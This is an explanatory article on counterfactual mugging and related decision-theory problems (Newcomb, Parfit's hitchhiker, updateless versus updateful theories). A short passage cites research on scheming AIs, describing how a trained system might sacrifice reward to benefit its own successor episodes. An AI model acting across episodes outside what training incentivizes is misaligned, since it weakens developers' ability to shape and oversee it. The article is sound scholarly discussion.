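# Counterfactual mugging and whether an agent should benefit other instances of itself

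## What is counterfactual mugging?

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. A stranger tosses a coin, the agent loses the toss, and the stranger asks for money. Paying will bring the agent nothing. But the stranger truthfully adds that if the agent had won, he would have given it a much larger sum, but only if it would have paid after losing. Vladimir Nesov put the problem in this form in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Decision theorists still disagree about whether the agent should pay.

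The problem is difficult partly because one can assess either the single act of paying or the rule "pay if asked". Judged after the toss, the act is a loss with no gain to offset it, but judged before the toss, the rule is a very good bet. The same conflict arises whenever an agent could give something up for another instance of itself, meaning another occurrence of the same decision procedure. That instance could be a copy, a simulation, the same system at an earlier or later time, or the self that would have existed had a coin landed heads.

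### Nesov's problem

The stranger in Nesov's post is Omega, a stock character in this literature who predicts people's choices reliably and never lies. Omega has tossed a fair coin, and it came up tails. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, provided Omega had predicted that the agent would hand over $100 after tails. Omega explains all this and asks for the $100.

Much of the post rules out the ordinary reasons for paying. Omega is honest, so the agent cannot treat the story as a scam. Paying changes nothing else in the world, so the agent cannot earn gratitude or protect a reputation by doing it. The agent will also never meet Omega again, so the $100 cannot be an investment in winning the prize on a later toss.

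A reader's example under the post shows how much these conditions matter. While you are out, your neighbour Bob spends $100 on a lottery ticket for you, one of the last two left, with a $10,000 prize. He picks the wrong one and would like his money back. One reply was that of course you owe it to him. Another was that you have a long friendship with Bob to look after and may want him to do the same again some day. Omega offers no such friendship, so a person who would repay Bob might still refuse to pay Omega.

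Nesov also rules out committing in advance. An agent that knew of the game before the toss could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it ever refused Omega. After tails, it would pay the $100 simply to avoid losing $1,000. Hardly anyone objects to signing such a contract. But Nesov's agent learns of the game only after the coin has landed, so whether it pays depends on how it makes decisions.

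A postscript closes one more exit. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a random event with several possible outcomes has all of them, each in its own world, and an agent might pay for the sake of a real counterpart who is collecting $10,000 elsewhere. Nesov therefore stipulates that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in practically all of these worlds, and that the agent does not care about the sliver where it lands otherwise. The $10,000 is then merely counterfactual: nobody receives it anywhere that matters to the agent. "Fair" has to describe the agent's ignorance of how the coin would land, and the stipulation brings a tacit condition with it. Omega must not have chosen to play because it foresaw tails. If it had, the agent never stood a chance of the prize, and a habit of paying would simply lose money. (Later variants go further and settle the coin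 by a fact of mathematics.)

Nesov ends by asking whether giving up the $100 is an example of winning. The word alludes to the slogan that rational agents should win, which comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, an essay the post lists as related. Both sides can claim the slogan, because an agent that refuses ends up $100 richer than one that pays, while agents that pay do better on average over both possible results of the coin toss.

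### The sum before the toss

An act is what the agent does on a particular occasion, given what it knows then. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does for each thing it might observe. In Nesov's game the agent has a choice only after tails, so there are just two policies, to pay if asked or to refuse. A branch is one way the coin might land, together with everything that follows from it. The two policies differ in only one act, but they lead to different amounts of money in both branches, because what Omega does after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails.

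Take first the agent's prior belief, the one it would have held before the toss, which gives each branch a probability of one half. Judged from there (*ex ante*, in the usual phrase), the policy of paying has an expected value of

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing has an expected value of zero, since no money changes hands in either branch. Now let the agent update, that is, revise its belief in the light of what it has observed. Tails has a probability of 1 and heads a probability of 0, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth nothing. The payoffs have not changed between the two calculations, and nobody has made a mistake about the coin. Only the weights on the branches differ.

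Decision theorists call an agent updateful if it chooses after conditioning on what it has observed, and updateless if it follows the policy that looked best before the observation. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes updateful reasoning as weak in cases where a choice is suboptimal on its own but part of an optimal policy. Handing over the $100 is such a choice, but that does not show that the agent ought to do it. An updateful reasoner can accept that the policy was optimal and still ask why an agent who knows the coin came up tails should follow it.

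Omega need not be anything like infallible for the *ex ante* sum to come out in favour of paying. Suppose that after heads it predicts correctly with probability r, whichever kind of agent it is dealing with. Payers then miss the prize now and again, and refusers sometimes get it by mistake:

Paying: 0.5 × r × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $5,000r − $50

Refusing: 0.5 × (1 − r) × $10,000 = $5,000(1 − r)

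Paying has the higher expected value when $5,000(2r − 1) exceeds $50, which is true for any r above 0.505. At r = 0.9, the paying policy is worth $4,450 and the refusing policy $500. At r = 0.5, Omega is guessing, and refusing is better by the $50 that a payer expects to lose. The threshold is low because the prize is a hundred times the payment. Paying is better only if Omega can distinguish payers from refusers. A predictor that expected everyone to pay would be right about every payer, but it would reward refusers just as often, so there would be no reason to pay. More generally, a payer's chance of the prize must be more than one percentage point higher than a refuser's.

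This calculation assumes that the agent should expect to meet Omega rather than some other predictor. Another reader of Nesov's post invented "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to exactly those agents who would have refused Omega. If the agent has a probability q of meeting No-mega and 1 − q of meeting a perfect Omega, paying is worth (1 − q) × $4,950 and refusing is worth q × $10,000, so paying is better only if q is below about 0.33. One reply in the thread was that the agent has in fact met Omega and not No-mega. But this reply uses the observation that Omega has turned up, while the case for paying requires the agent to ignore the observation that the coin landed tails. A defender of paying needs to explain why the agent may use the first observation but must ignore the second.

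### An earlier version and a later one

The idea seems to be older than Nesov's post. A comment on the post quotes a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran on the views of Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. In von Korff's story, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. The traveller can give the beggar a penny. The god gives a gold coin only to a traveller who would have given the penny if he had met a beggar instead. A traveller who cares only about himself and has met a beggar seems to have no reason to give. Von Korff thought an agent should plan all its future decisions to maximise its current expected utility and then stick to the plan, which would mean giving the penny.

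Easwaran found the result odd but had some sympathy with it. He also reported von Korff's remark that if such encounters were people's only way to get food, everyone would notice that generous people did well, and generosity would spread. This remark depends on the encounters happening every day. Nesov's version is harder to accept because the encounter happens only once, so later gains can't make up for a loss.

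Counterfactual mugging doesn't require a supernatural being. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game that it treats as equivalent. Alice draws a card that is either high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob, who understands how Alice thinks, then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, she is tempted to show it, because p then drops to 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a whole dollar whenever she draws one. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents every time. So an Alice who hides a low card gives up 25 cents for certain, while the Alice who would have drawn a high card saves 75 cents. People play something like this game when they decline to comment on harmless matters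 so that their silence on harmful ones won't give them away.

### Neighbouring problems

Counterfactual mugging descends from Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version in which a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind. When the agent chooses, it does not know whether the $1,000,000 is there. Any benefit associated with leaving the $1,000 goes to the same agent that left it, when it opens the opaque box a minute later.

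In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) specifies that the predictor has put $1 million in one box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take just that box upon seeing it full. An agent that sees the million knows everything relevant and could take the extra $1,000 at no risk. But if the prediction was right, the million is there only because the agent's policy is to leave the $1,000.

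Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure in a more everyday setting. A driver who is good at reading faces finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she judges that he will pay her once they arrive. In town he is safe, she cannot make him pay, and he would lose nothing by keeping the money. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* calls the two problems isomorphic. When the hitchhiker chooses whether to pay, he knows that he has been lucky and that he is alive because he is the kind of person who pays.

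The agent in counterfactual mugging also chooses in full knowledge, but it knows that it lost the coin toss. A hitchhiker who pays the driver has already benefited from his policy of paying, whereas an agent that pays Omega only loses money, because its policy would have benefited it only if the coin had landed the other way. This is why someone may take one box in Newcomb's problem and pay the driver, yet be unwilling to pay Omega.

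Counterfactual mugging has little in common with Pascal's mugging besides the name. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger with no credentials promises an astronomical reward in return for a small payment, and the puzzle is whether a vast payoff can outweigh the minute probability that he is telling the truth. Any reward would come in the agent's own future. In Nesov's problem, the agent has no doubt that Omega is telling the truth and is certain that it will get nothing for paying.

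### Instances and episodes

Yudkowsky and Soares explain how an act after tails could bear on what happens after heads by comparing an agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work properly they give the same answer to the same sum. The predictor holds a model of the agent's decision procedure, so the model and the agent are in that sense running the same calculation in two places. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) concludes that anyone considering what would happen if an agent chose differently must suppose that every instance of its decision process chose differently too. Philosophers who think a choice should be judged only by what it causes do not accept this.

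People rarely meet exact copies of themselves or near-perfect predictors. MacDermott and colleagues point out that AI systems may meet them often, because other agents can copy or inspect a system's code and weights. Training also creates many instances of one system. Developers commonly train a system over a long series of episodes. An episode is roughly the stretch of activity over which training scores the agent, such as one game of chess or one conversation with a user. For the agent in a given episode, the agents in earlier episodes are its predecessors and those in later episodes are its successors.

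In his report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith warns that what developers call an episode may differ from the "incentivized episode", which he defines as the period whose consequences training directly pressures a system to care about. To show the difference, he imagines an agent that each day can either take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 units to the next day's agent. If every agent gives, each one after the first receives 10, whereas each receives only 1 if every agent takes. Yet on any given day, the agent already has whatever its predecessor left it, and it gains by taking the 1. A myopic agent, which cares only about the reward of its own episode, is then in a position rather like that of Nesov's agent after tails, except that its sacrifice would benefit a successor that will actually exist.

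## What do the main decision theories tell the agent to do?

The theories in this dispute all have the agent maximise expected utility. It multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by a probability, adds up the results and takes the option with the highest total. Yudkowsky and Soares write the shared formula as

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) × U(o),

where a is an act, x is what the agent has observed, and U(o) is the utility of an outcome o. P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability that o would come about if the agent, having observed x, did a. The disagreement is about the hooked arrow. To work out what would happen if it paid, an agent has to imagine a world in which it pays, and a theory has to specify which other facts change along with the payment. In the sums below a dollar counts as one unit of utility, and Nesov's Omega predicts perfectly.

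### Why CDT and EDT agents refuse

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act with the best causal effects, given its present beliefs. It maximises

E[U | do(act = a), observation = x],

the expected utility of making the act a, given the observation x. The operator "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents a situation as a graph with arrows running from causes to effects. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* sets out the procedure. The agent finds the node that stands for its act, cuts the arrows leading into that node, sets the node to a, and recalculates only what lies downstream. Everything else stays as it was.

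*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) points out that in Newcomb's problem, CDT cuts the link between the act and the agent's source code, even though the predictor examined that code. The probability p that the opaque box contains the million is therefore the same for either act. Taking only that box is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so a CDT agent takes both whatever p is.

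In Nesov's problem, the agent has seen the coin land tails. Paying causes it to lose $100 and has no other effect, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. The agent therefore refuses.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act that would be the best news. It maximises

E[U | act = a, observation = x].

An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) treats its own act as evidence and updates its beliefs accordingly, without removing any arrows from its causal graph. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, leaving the $1,000 behind is strong evidence that the other box contains the million. The expected value of taking one box is then $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both, so an EDT agent takes one.

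The same agent also refuses to pay Omega, because it already knows that the coin landed tails. Paying would be strong evidence that Omega predicted it would pay, and therefore that Omega would have given it $10,000 after heads. But the agent now gives heads a probability of zero, so that $10,000 adds nothing to the expected value of paying, which is again −$100.

An EDT agent refuses to pay Nesov's Omega only because it has seen the coin, whereas a CDT agent would refuse even without seeing it, because nothing it does now can cause a different prediction. Suppose Omega makes its prediction, tosses the coin out of sight, and asks the agent to write "pay" or "refuse" on a card that takes effect only if the coin landed tails. For the EDT agent, writing "pay" is now worth $4,950, since it is evidence of a prediction that brings $10,000 half the time. The CDT agent still refuses. If the probability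 that Omega predicted payment is p, the CDT agent values writing "pay" at $5,000p − $50 and writing "refuse" at $5,000p.

### Why timeless decision theory gave no clear answer

Yudkowsky had been working on a theory for agents that other agents can copy or predict. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, represents the decision-maker as a computation inside a causal network. An agent working out what to do does not yet know the output of its own deliberation. Timeless decision theory (TDT) therefore puts a node for that output into the graph, with arrows to everything that depends on it, including what a twin does or a predictor forecasts. The agent imagines setting this node, where a CDT agent would set only its own physical act. Roughly, it maximises

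E[U | do(output of this computation = a), what else the agent knows].

Timeless decision theory tells the agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem, because the output of the agent's decision algorithm determines both the act and the prediction. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) claims that the theory succeeds on 95% of the Newcomb-like problems its author had seen in the literature, including Parfit's hitchhiker.

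Timeless decision theory did not solve counterfactual mugging. Yudkowsky discussed the problem in a July 2009 post, *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, with stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000. He was certain that the agent should pay. An agent that expected many such encounters would rewrite itself into one that pays, so paying was the only "reflectively consistent" choice, meaning the only one that would not leave the agent wanting a different decision procedure. But he had no general theory that produced this answer. By the time Omega asks for the $1,000, the agent knows how the coin landed and that it will not get the million. Yudkowsky wanted the agent to decide as if it did not know this, and then to act on that decision despite knowing. He could describe this informally but could not turn it into an algorithm.

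Under TDT, setting the output to "pay" changes both the agent's act after tails and the prediction Omega uses after heads, a connection that CDT leaves out. If the agent's beliefs still leave the coin's outcome open, paying has an expected value of $4,950. If the agent knows the coin landed tails, it has no chance of the prize, and paying has an expected value of −$100. TDT proposed a way to imagine choosing differently but kept the ordinary practice of updating on observations, and its verdict in this problem depends on that practice.

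The same post describes another gap in TDT that is easy to confuse with this one. TDT works when the other party's behaviour depends only on the agent's own choice. It runs into a regress when each party's choice depends on how the other's choice depends on its own, as in "I cooperate only if you cooperate only if I do". Counterfactual mugging has no such regress, because Omega responds to a single prediction about a single act.

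### UDT

Three weeks later Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the first statement of what people soon called updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S, which receives an input X containing all its memories and sense data and returns an output Y. The world is a program, or one of several possible programs, that runs S. If S returns Y when given X, every program that calls S on X receives Y. The choice also affects programs that contain another routine logically equivalent to S.

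For each possible output Y, the algorithm estimates how all the programs it cares about would run, and it returns the output that maximises

Σ P_Y(E) × U(E),

where E is a complete history of those programs and P_Y(E) is the probability of that history on the supposition that S returns Y to X. At no point does S delete the worlds that its input seems to rule out.

Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging, written as a short program. (He has the agent pay after heads; the labels here follow Nesov.) The AI begins with $100. If the coin lands tails, the program runs S on the input "tails" and subtracts $100 if S answers "give". If the coin lands heads, the program runs Omega's prediction of what S would answer to "tails" and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give". Both branches therefore depend on S's answer to "tails". If S gives, the AI ends with nothing after tails and $10,100 after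 heads, an average of $5,050. If S refuses, the AI ends with $100 either way. Giving yields $4,950 more on average, so S pays.

Such an agent can still respond to evidence, as Dai's next example shows. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the AI states a probability that the next ball will be red, and more accurate statements score better. The best algorithm gives 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, as if it had updated. The probability it gives after one red ball affects its score only in runs that begin with a red ball. The other runs add the same amount to its score whatever probability it gives there, so they don't affect which one is best.

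This cancelling explains why updating usually does no harm. An updateless agent chooses differently from an updateful one only when its response to one observation affects worlds where it observes something else. This is uncommon in ordinary life, but it happens in counterfactual mugging because, when the coin lands heads, Omega decides whether to pay by predicting how the agent would have responded to tails.

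*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010) reduces the idea to maximising unconditional expected utility. Dai's original algorithm did this for one input at a time. He later changed it to choose the whole mapping from inputs to outputs together, because separate choices can fail to coordinate. Suppose two copies see the labels "1" and "2" and win only if they name different colours. "Red if 1, blue if 2" is a winning policy, but a copy that considers only its own answer has no obvious way to arrive at it. In the revised form the agent chooses the policy π that maximises

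Σ P(w) × U(π, w),

where w ranges over possible worlds and P is the prior. Nesov's agent has a choice after only one observation, so for it the two versions agree.

UDT supplied the general rule that Yudkowsky was missing, but it requires the algorithm to judge how its own answer relates to Omega's prediction. Dai assigned this task to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and did not say how to build it.

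### FDT and subjunctive dependence

Functional decision theory (FDT) takes up both lines of work. In the definition that Yudkowsky and Soares give, an FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result. It maximises

E[U | do(FDT(x) = a)],

where FDT(x) stands for the output of its decision function on the observation x. (The full formula also lists the agent's beliefs and its graph among the function's inputs.) Here x has moved. In the formulas for CDT and EDT, x stands behind the bar as a fact the agent takes for granted. In FDT it is an input to the function, and it determines which output the agent imagines changing.

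In FDT, subjunctive dependence is the relation between a function and the systems that compute it. A predictor's forecast depends on the agent's function in this way. The smoking lesion is the standard example of correlation without such dependence. In an imaginary world, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent abstains, at least on the usual formulation, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, as a CDT agent does, because the lesion does not work by predicting anyone's decisions. In Newcomb's problem, however, the FDT agent takes one box, whereas a CDT agent takes both.

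In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent sees the million and still leaves the extra $1,000. It compares what follows if its function, given the sight of a full box, returns "one" or "both". If the function returns "one", the 99% accurate predictor has probably filled the box. If it returns "both", the box is probably empty, and the agent probably never sees the full box it is now responding to. Assuming that the agent takes both boxes whenever it finds the second one empty, the expected values are $990,010 for "one" and $11,000 for "both".

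The same reasoning applies to Omega's offer. When the agent sees tails, it considers what its function should output on "tails". That output determines both whether the agent pays after tails and whether Omega rewards it after heads. The expected value of "pay" is therefore still $4,950, as it was before the toss, so the agent pays.

FDT differs from CDT in two ways. It considers how the output of the agent's decision function affects every copy and prediction of the agent, and it does not condition on the coin having landed tails. Only the second difference is decisive here. An agent that kept the first but conditioned on tails would still treat its choice as changing Omega's prediction, but that prediction could no longer affect any money it might receive. Paying would only lose it $100, so it would refuse.

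FDT's best-known weakness is that it asks an agent to suppose that its decision function returns a different output from the one it actually returns. A deterministic function has only one output for a given input, so this supposition is a mathematical falsehood, like 6288 + 1048 equalling 3159. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to calculate probabilities under such a supposition. He asks why the agent could not instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a certain way, which is an ordinary proposition that might be true or false. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that finding out what depends on a decision function, as experiments reveal causes, is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The objection is serious for FDT as a general theory, but the case for paying Omega does not depend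 on answering it. An agent can adopt something like Schwarz's supposition, choose without conditioning on the coin having landed tails, and still pay.

### Separating dependence from updating

Decision theories differ on two questions that writers often conflate. The first is about dependence, and asks whether the agent should consider what its choice causes, what its choice is evidence for, or what depends on its decision function. The second is whether the agent should condition on what it has observed. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* already treated policy selection and logical counterfactuals as separate ideas. MacDermott and colleagues use mechanised causal graphs to make the separation exact.

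An ordinary causal graph has a node for each event or quantity. A mechanised graph also has a node for each one's mechanism, which determines how it responds to its causes. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's decision rule, such as "pay if the coin lands tails". A predictor who studies an agent learns about its rule, so an arrow runs from the rule to the mechanism behind the prediction, and from there to the prediction.

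For Nesov's problem, the graph contains the coin, the act, the prediction and the money. The agent's decision rule influences both the act and the prediction. An agent that wants to do what it would have committed itself to doing must change the CDT formula in two ways. It must choose its decision rule instead of its act, and it must stop conditioning on its observation. MacDermott and colleagues argue that both changes are necessary, as the mugging illustrates.

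Suppose the agent chooses its rule but still conditions on the coin having landed tails. Choosing the rule "pay" changes the prediction, but the prediction matters only if the coin landed heads. The agent has ruled that out, so paying is worth −$100.

Now suppose that it stops conditioning but still chooses only its act. If it reasons causally, imagining the act of paying leaves the rule and the prediction where they were. It expects to lose $100 half the time and gains nothing in exchange. If it reasons evidentially, it does no better, because it hands over money only after tails. To suppose that it pays is to suppose that the coin landed tails, and the observation it had set aside comes straight back. (The card in the earlier variant avoided this because the agent filled it in whichever way the coin had landed. What it wrote was in effect a rule.)

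With both changes in place, the agent is back at the sum from before the toss, and it pays.

Combining the three kinds of dependence with the two attitudes to observation gives six theories. The verdicts for the two versions of Newcomb's problem come from MacDermott and colleagues. Those in the last column come from applying the same formulas to Nesov's counterfactual mugging.

| Theory | Quantity maximised | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb, box full | Counterfactual mugging, after tails |
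|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[U \| act, observation] | One box | Both boxes | Refuse |
| CDT | E[U \| do(act), observation] | Both boxes | Both boxes | Refuse |
| Updateful FDT | E[U \| do(act), observation], with logical dependence | One box | Both boxes | Refuse |
| Updateless EDT | E[U \| rule] | One box | One box | Pay |
| Updateless CDT | E[U \| do(rule)] | One box | One box | Pay |
| FDT | E[U \| do(rule)], with logical dependence | One box | One box | Pay |

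UDT belongs in the bottom row, or very near it. Dai seems to have meant it as an evidential theory, but MacDermott and colleagues think its notion of dependence is the same as FDT's. They also warn that neither theory has a full formal definition.

An agent can one-box in Newcomb's problem and still refuse to pay Omega, as the rows for EDT and updateful FDT show. Both agents leave the $1,000 behind because they do not yet know what the opaque box contains, and their choice affects what they should expect to find there. That reason no longer applies once they can see the million or how the coin landed. One-boxers often point out that they end up rich, but this therefore does not directly support paying. Someone who one-boxes on evidential grounds needs a further argument for setting aside what she has seen.

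Each of these six theories gives the same verdict on transparent Newcomb as on the mugging. Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure as transparent Newcomb, so none of them recommends paying the driver but refusing to pay Omega. TDT came closest in 2009, when Yudkowsky counted the hitchhiker among its successes but had no derivation for the mugging. Anyone who wants to combine the two verdicts needs a principle beyond the choice of dependence.

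The row for updateless CDT may also look odd, because the theory is causal but its agent one-boxes. The predictor based her forecast on the agent's rule, so if we treat the rule as something the agent sets, setting it is a cause of what is in the box. A traditional causal theorist will reply that by the time the agent chooses, the rule the predictor examined is as much in the past as the filling of the box. So it is debatable how much of CDT remains once the agent may choose its rule in this way.

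The three updateless rows of the table are identical, so the table does not show why the kind of dependence matters. The updateless theories do differ in a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with the same source code. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each agent 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other agent gets 0. An agent that assigns its twin a fixed probability p of cooperating expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. An updateless CDT agent also defects, because there is no observation to condition on and, in a physical causal graph, its choice of rule has no effect on its twin's rule. An FDT agent treats the two rules as one computation, so it compares 2 from mutual cooperation with 1 from mutual defection and cooperates. An updateless EDT agent also cooperates, because its own rule is evidence of its twin's.

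Refusing to update does not always make an agent more willing to pay. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes an AI investor that sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal will happen and can predict the investor perfectly. He sends a letter asking for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the investor will pay, or there is a scandal and it will refuse. An EDT agent that has received the letter pays, even though paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. It pays because paying is proof that there is no scandal, and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million.

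Before the letter arrives, a policy of paying has an average loss of $100.2 million, because the agent pays $100 million in 99.6% of cases and suffers the scandal in the rest. A policy of refusing has an average loss of $0.6 million. An updateless EDT agent therefore refuses to pay the researcher, although the same formula would lead it to pay Omega.

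## Should the agent pay once the coin has landed?

Both sides accept that a policy of paying had the higher expected value before the toss, and that paying the $100 after tails gains the agent nothing. They disagree about whether the earlier expected value gives an agent that has seen tails any reason to pay.

### Good policies and irrational acts

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* gives a general reason for choosing between whole policies. An agent that does so can always pick the policy of responding to each observation exactly as an updateful agent would, so it never does worse than the updateful agent when both are judged by the prior. It does better with Omega, because an updateful agent that has seen tails will keep the $100 however good the policy of paying looked beforehand.

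This comparison scores each agent by its average over both branches, but a refuser will question why that average should still matter after tails. A good disposition can lead to an irrational act. Derek Parfit gives an example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a while, so the threats stop working on him. He says he loves his children and invites the robber to kill them. Taking the drug was rational because it left the robber with nothing to gain by threatening, but it doesn't follow that the invitation was rational too. Similarly, an agent might benefit from being the sort that gives Omega $100 and still be irrational to hand it over.

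Allan Gibbard and William Harper defended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem along these lines. They wrote that if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, "irrationality will be richly rewarded" (quoted in Meacham 2009, *Binding and Its Consequences*). Schwarz calls it standard lore in decision theory that it would sometimes be better to be irrational.

Meacham doesn't find Gibbard and Harper's answer very satisfying. It shows that a causal decision theorist can consistently call the richer agents irrational, but gives nobody else a reason to agree. If one way of deciding predictably makes people richer, that looks like at least some evidence in its favour.

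How far this supports paying depends on which agents we compare. Payers in Omega's game are richer on average, but among agents who have seen what Nesov's agent has seen, refusers are better off. Schwarz gives the example of someone who notices that First Class passengers are rich and concludes that he should fly First Class. Those passengers didn't get rich by flying First Class, so buying a ticket won't make him rich either.

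A defender of paying can at least argue that Omega's game is fair. In the LessWrong debates, a problem counts as unfair if it penalises an agent for the theory it holds. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT, which would make the belief harmful to hold without making it false. One reply is that anybody can invent such a world for any theory, and that FDT is supposed to do well only on fair problems. Omega responds only to what the agent would do if asked, whatever theory the agent holds. So a refuser can't dismiss the $10,000 as a reward for holding a bad theory, though she can still say that only the payoff in her own branch should count.

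Updating can also lose an agent money in the actual world, not just in a counterfactual branch. Meacham takes an example from Frank Arntzenius, in which the Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win or lose that bet. An EDT agent told that it will win prefers the Red Sox, since winning $2 beats winning $1, and it has the same preference if told that it will lose, since losing $1 beats losing $2. So it always bets on the Red Sox and should expect to finish $7 down, whereas always betting on the Yankees has an expected gain of $7. A CDT agent avoids this loss while still updating, because it treats the forecast as irrelevant to who will win, so the example counts against updateful EDT but not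 against other updateful theories.

One could object more radically that the agent's earlier point of view doesn't matter at all. The philosopher Brian Hedden defends "time-slice rationality", the view that what a person rationally ought to do at a time depends only on her mental states at that time. On this view, her past attitudes have no more authority over her than a stranger's. If Hedden is right, then even if Nesov's agent would have favoured paying an hour ago, that gives it no reason to pay now.

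Meacham considers a similar worry about why an agent should choose what seems reasonable by its initial credences (its degrees of belief) rather than its current ones. He answers that the question is hard to state without assuming the answer. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by one's current credences, updateless choices will look unreasonable. If it means following an updateless rule, an agent that follows the rule is already doing what is reasonable now. He would judge the rules by how intuitive their verdicts are. This is a good defence against the charge that paying makes no sense, but it won't persuade someone who refuses to pay. Nesov himself says that giving up the $100 seems absurd once the coin has landed.

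### What the agent would have committed itself to

The uncontroversial way for an agent to commit to paying is to sign a contract before the toss. Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defends agents who can follow through without one. He calls an agent sophisticated if it foresees its own refusal and plans around it, and resolute if it adopts the plan of paying and then carries it out.

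Suppose that the agent hears of Omega's game in advance and that a binding contract costs $10. The sophisticated agent buys the contract and ends up with $9,990 after heads or a loss of $110 after tails. The resolute agent does without the contract and gets $10,000 or loses $100, so it is $10 better off either way. This advantage doesn't show that the resolute agent does best after tails, because it could then save another $100 by dropping its plan. A defender of resolute choice has to say that Omega would never have counted an agent willing to drop the plan as a payer, so such an agent would have needed the contract.

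In a 1989 article on dynamic consistency, the economist Mark Machina gave a different reason for letting the past affect a choice. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. Abigail wins the toss. If the mother now ignored what might have happened, she would be back where she started and would want to toss again, and then again. Instead she tells Benjamin that he has had his chance. Machina argues that discarding the branches that didn't happen takes a substantive assumption, which consistency alone doesn't require.

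Nesov's agent also had its chance, and someone who favors paying may say that the lost chance should count for something. But the mother cares about fairness, and the fairness of the toss is part of what actually happened, since Abigail won the treat fairly. Nesov's agent cares about money, so having once had a chance of $10,000 doesn't make up for losing $100 unless the agent values chances of money in themselves.

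Resolute choice has a more basic limitation here, because Nesov's agent never had the chance to make a plan. Meacham's own proposal doesn't require one. He defines a comprehensive strategy (CS) as a function that picks an act for every decision problem, where a decision problem includes the agent's credences at the time, its utilities and its options. An agent then performs the act selected by the strategy that maximises

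Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w),

where iu(w) is the initial utility of a possible world w and ic(w : CS) is the initial credence in w on the supposition that the agent follows the strategy. The supposition can be causal or evidential. Meacham calls this committal decision theory in the 2009 draft and cohesive decision theory in the version published in 2010. It has the agent do what it would have bound itself to do, whether or not it ever had the opportunity. Evidence still matters, because a strategy can assign different acts to agents with different current credences. For Nesov's agent, the evidential form of the rule recommends paying, as long as the initial credences leave the coin open.

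Meacham arrives at this rule through Satan's apple, a case from Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, making infinitely many offers in two minutes. Each piece gives her utility equal to its size, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from Eden, a utility loss of 10. No single piece makes the difference between finitely and infinitely many, so she does better to accept each offer, and she ends up 9 worse off than if she had taken nothing. If she could bind herself, she could take the first hundred pieces and stop. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that Eve's decision theory is fine and that she only lacks the useful ability to bind herself.

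This verdict rests on what Meacham calls the Binding Principle, which says that a theory's counterintuitive results don't count against it if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves. He rejects the principle because telling Eve she would be all right if she could bind herself only tells her that she would be all right in a different situation. The theory's failure would be excusable if no rule could help her, but his own rule does, without any binding.

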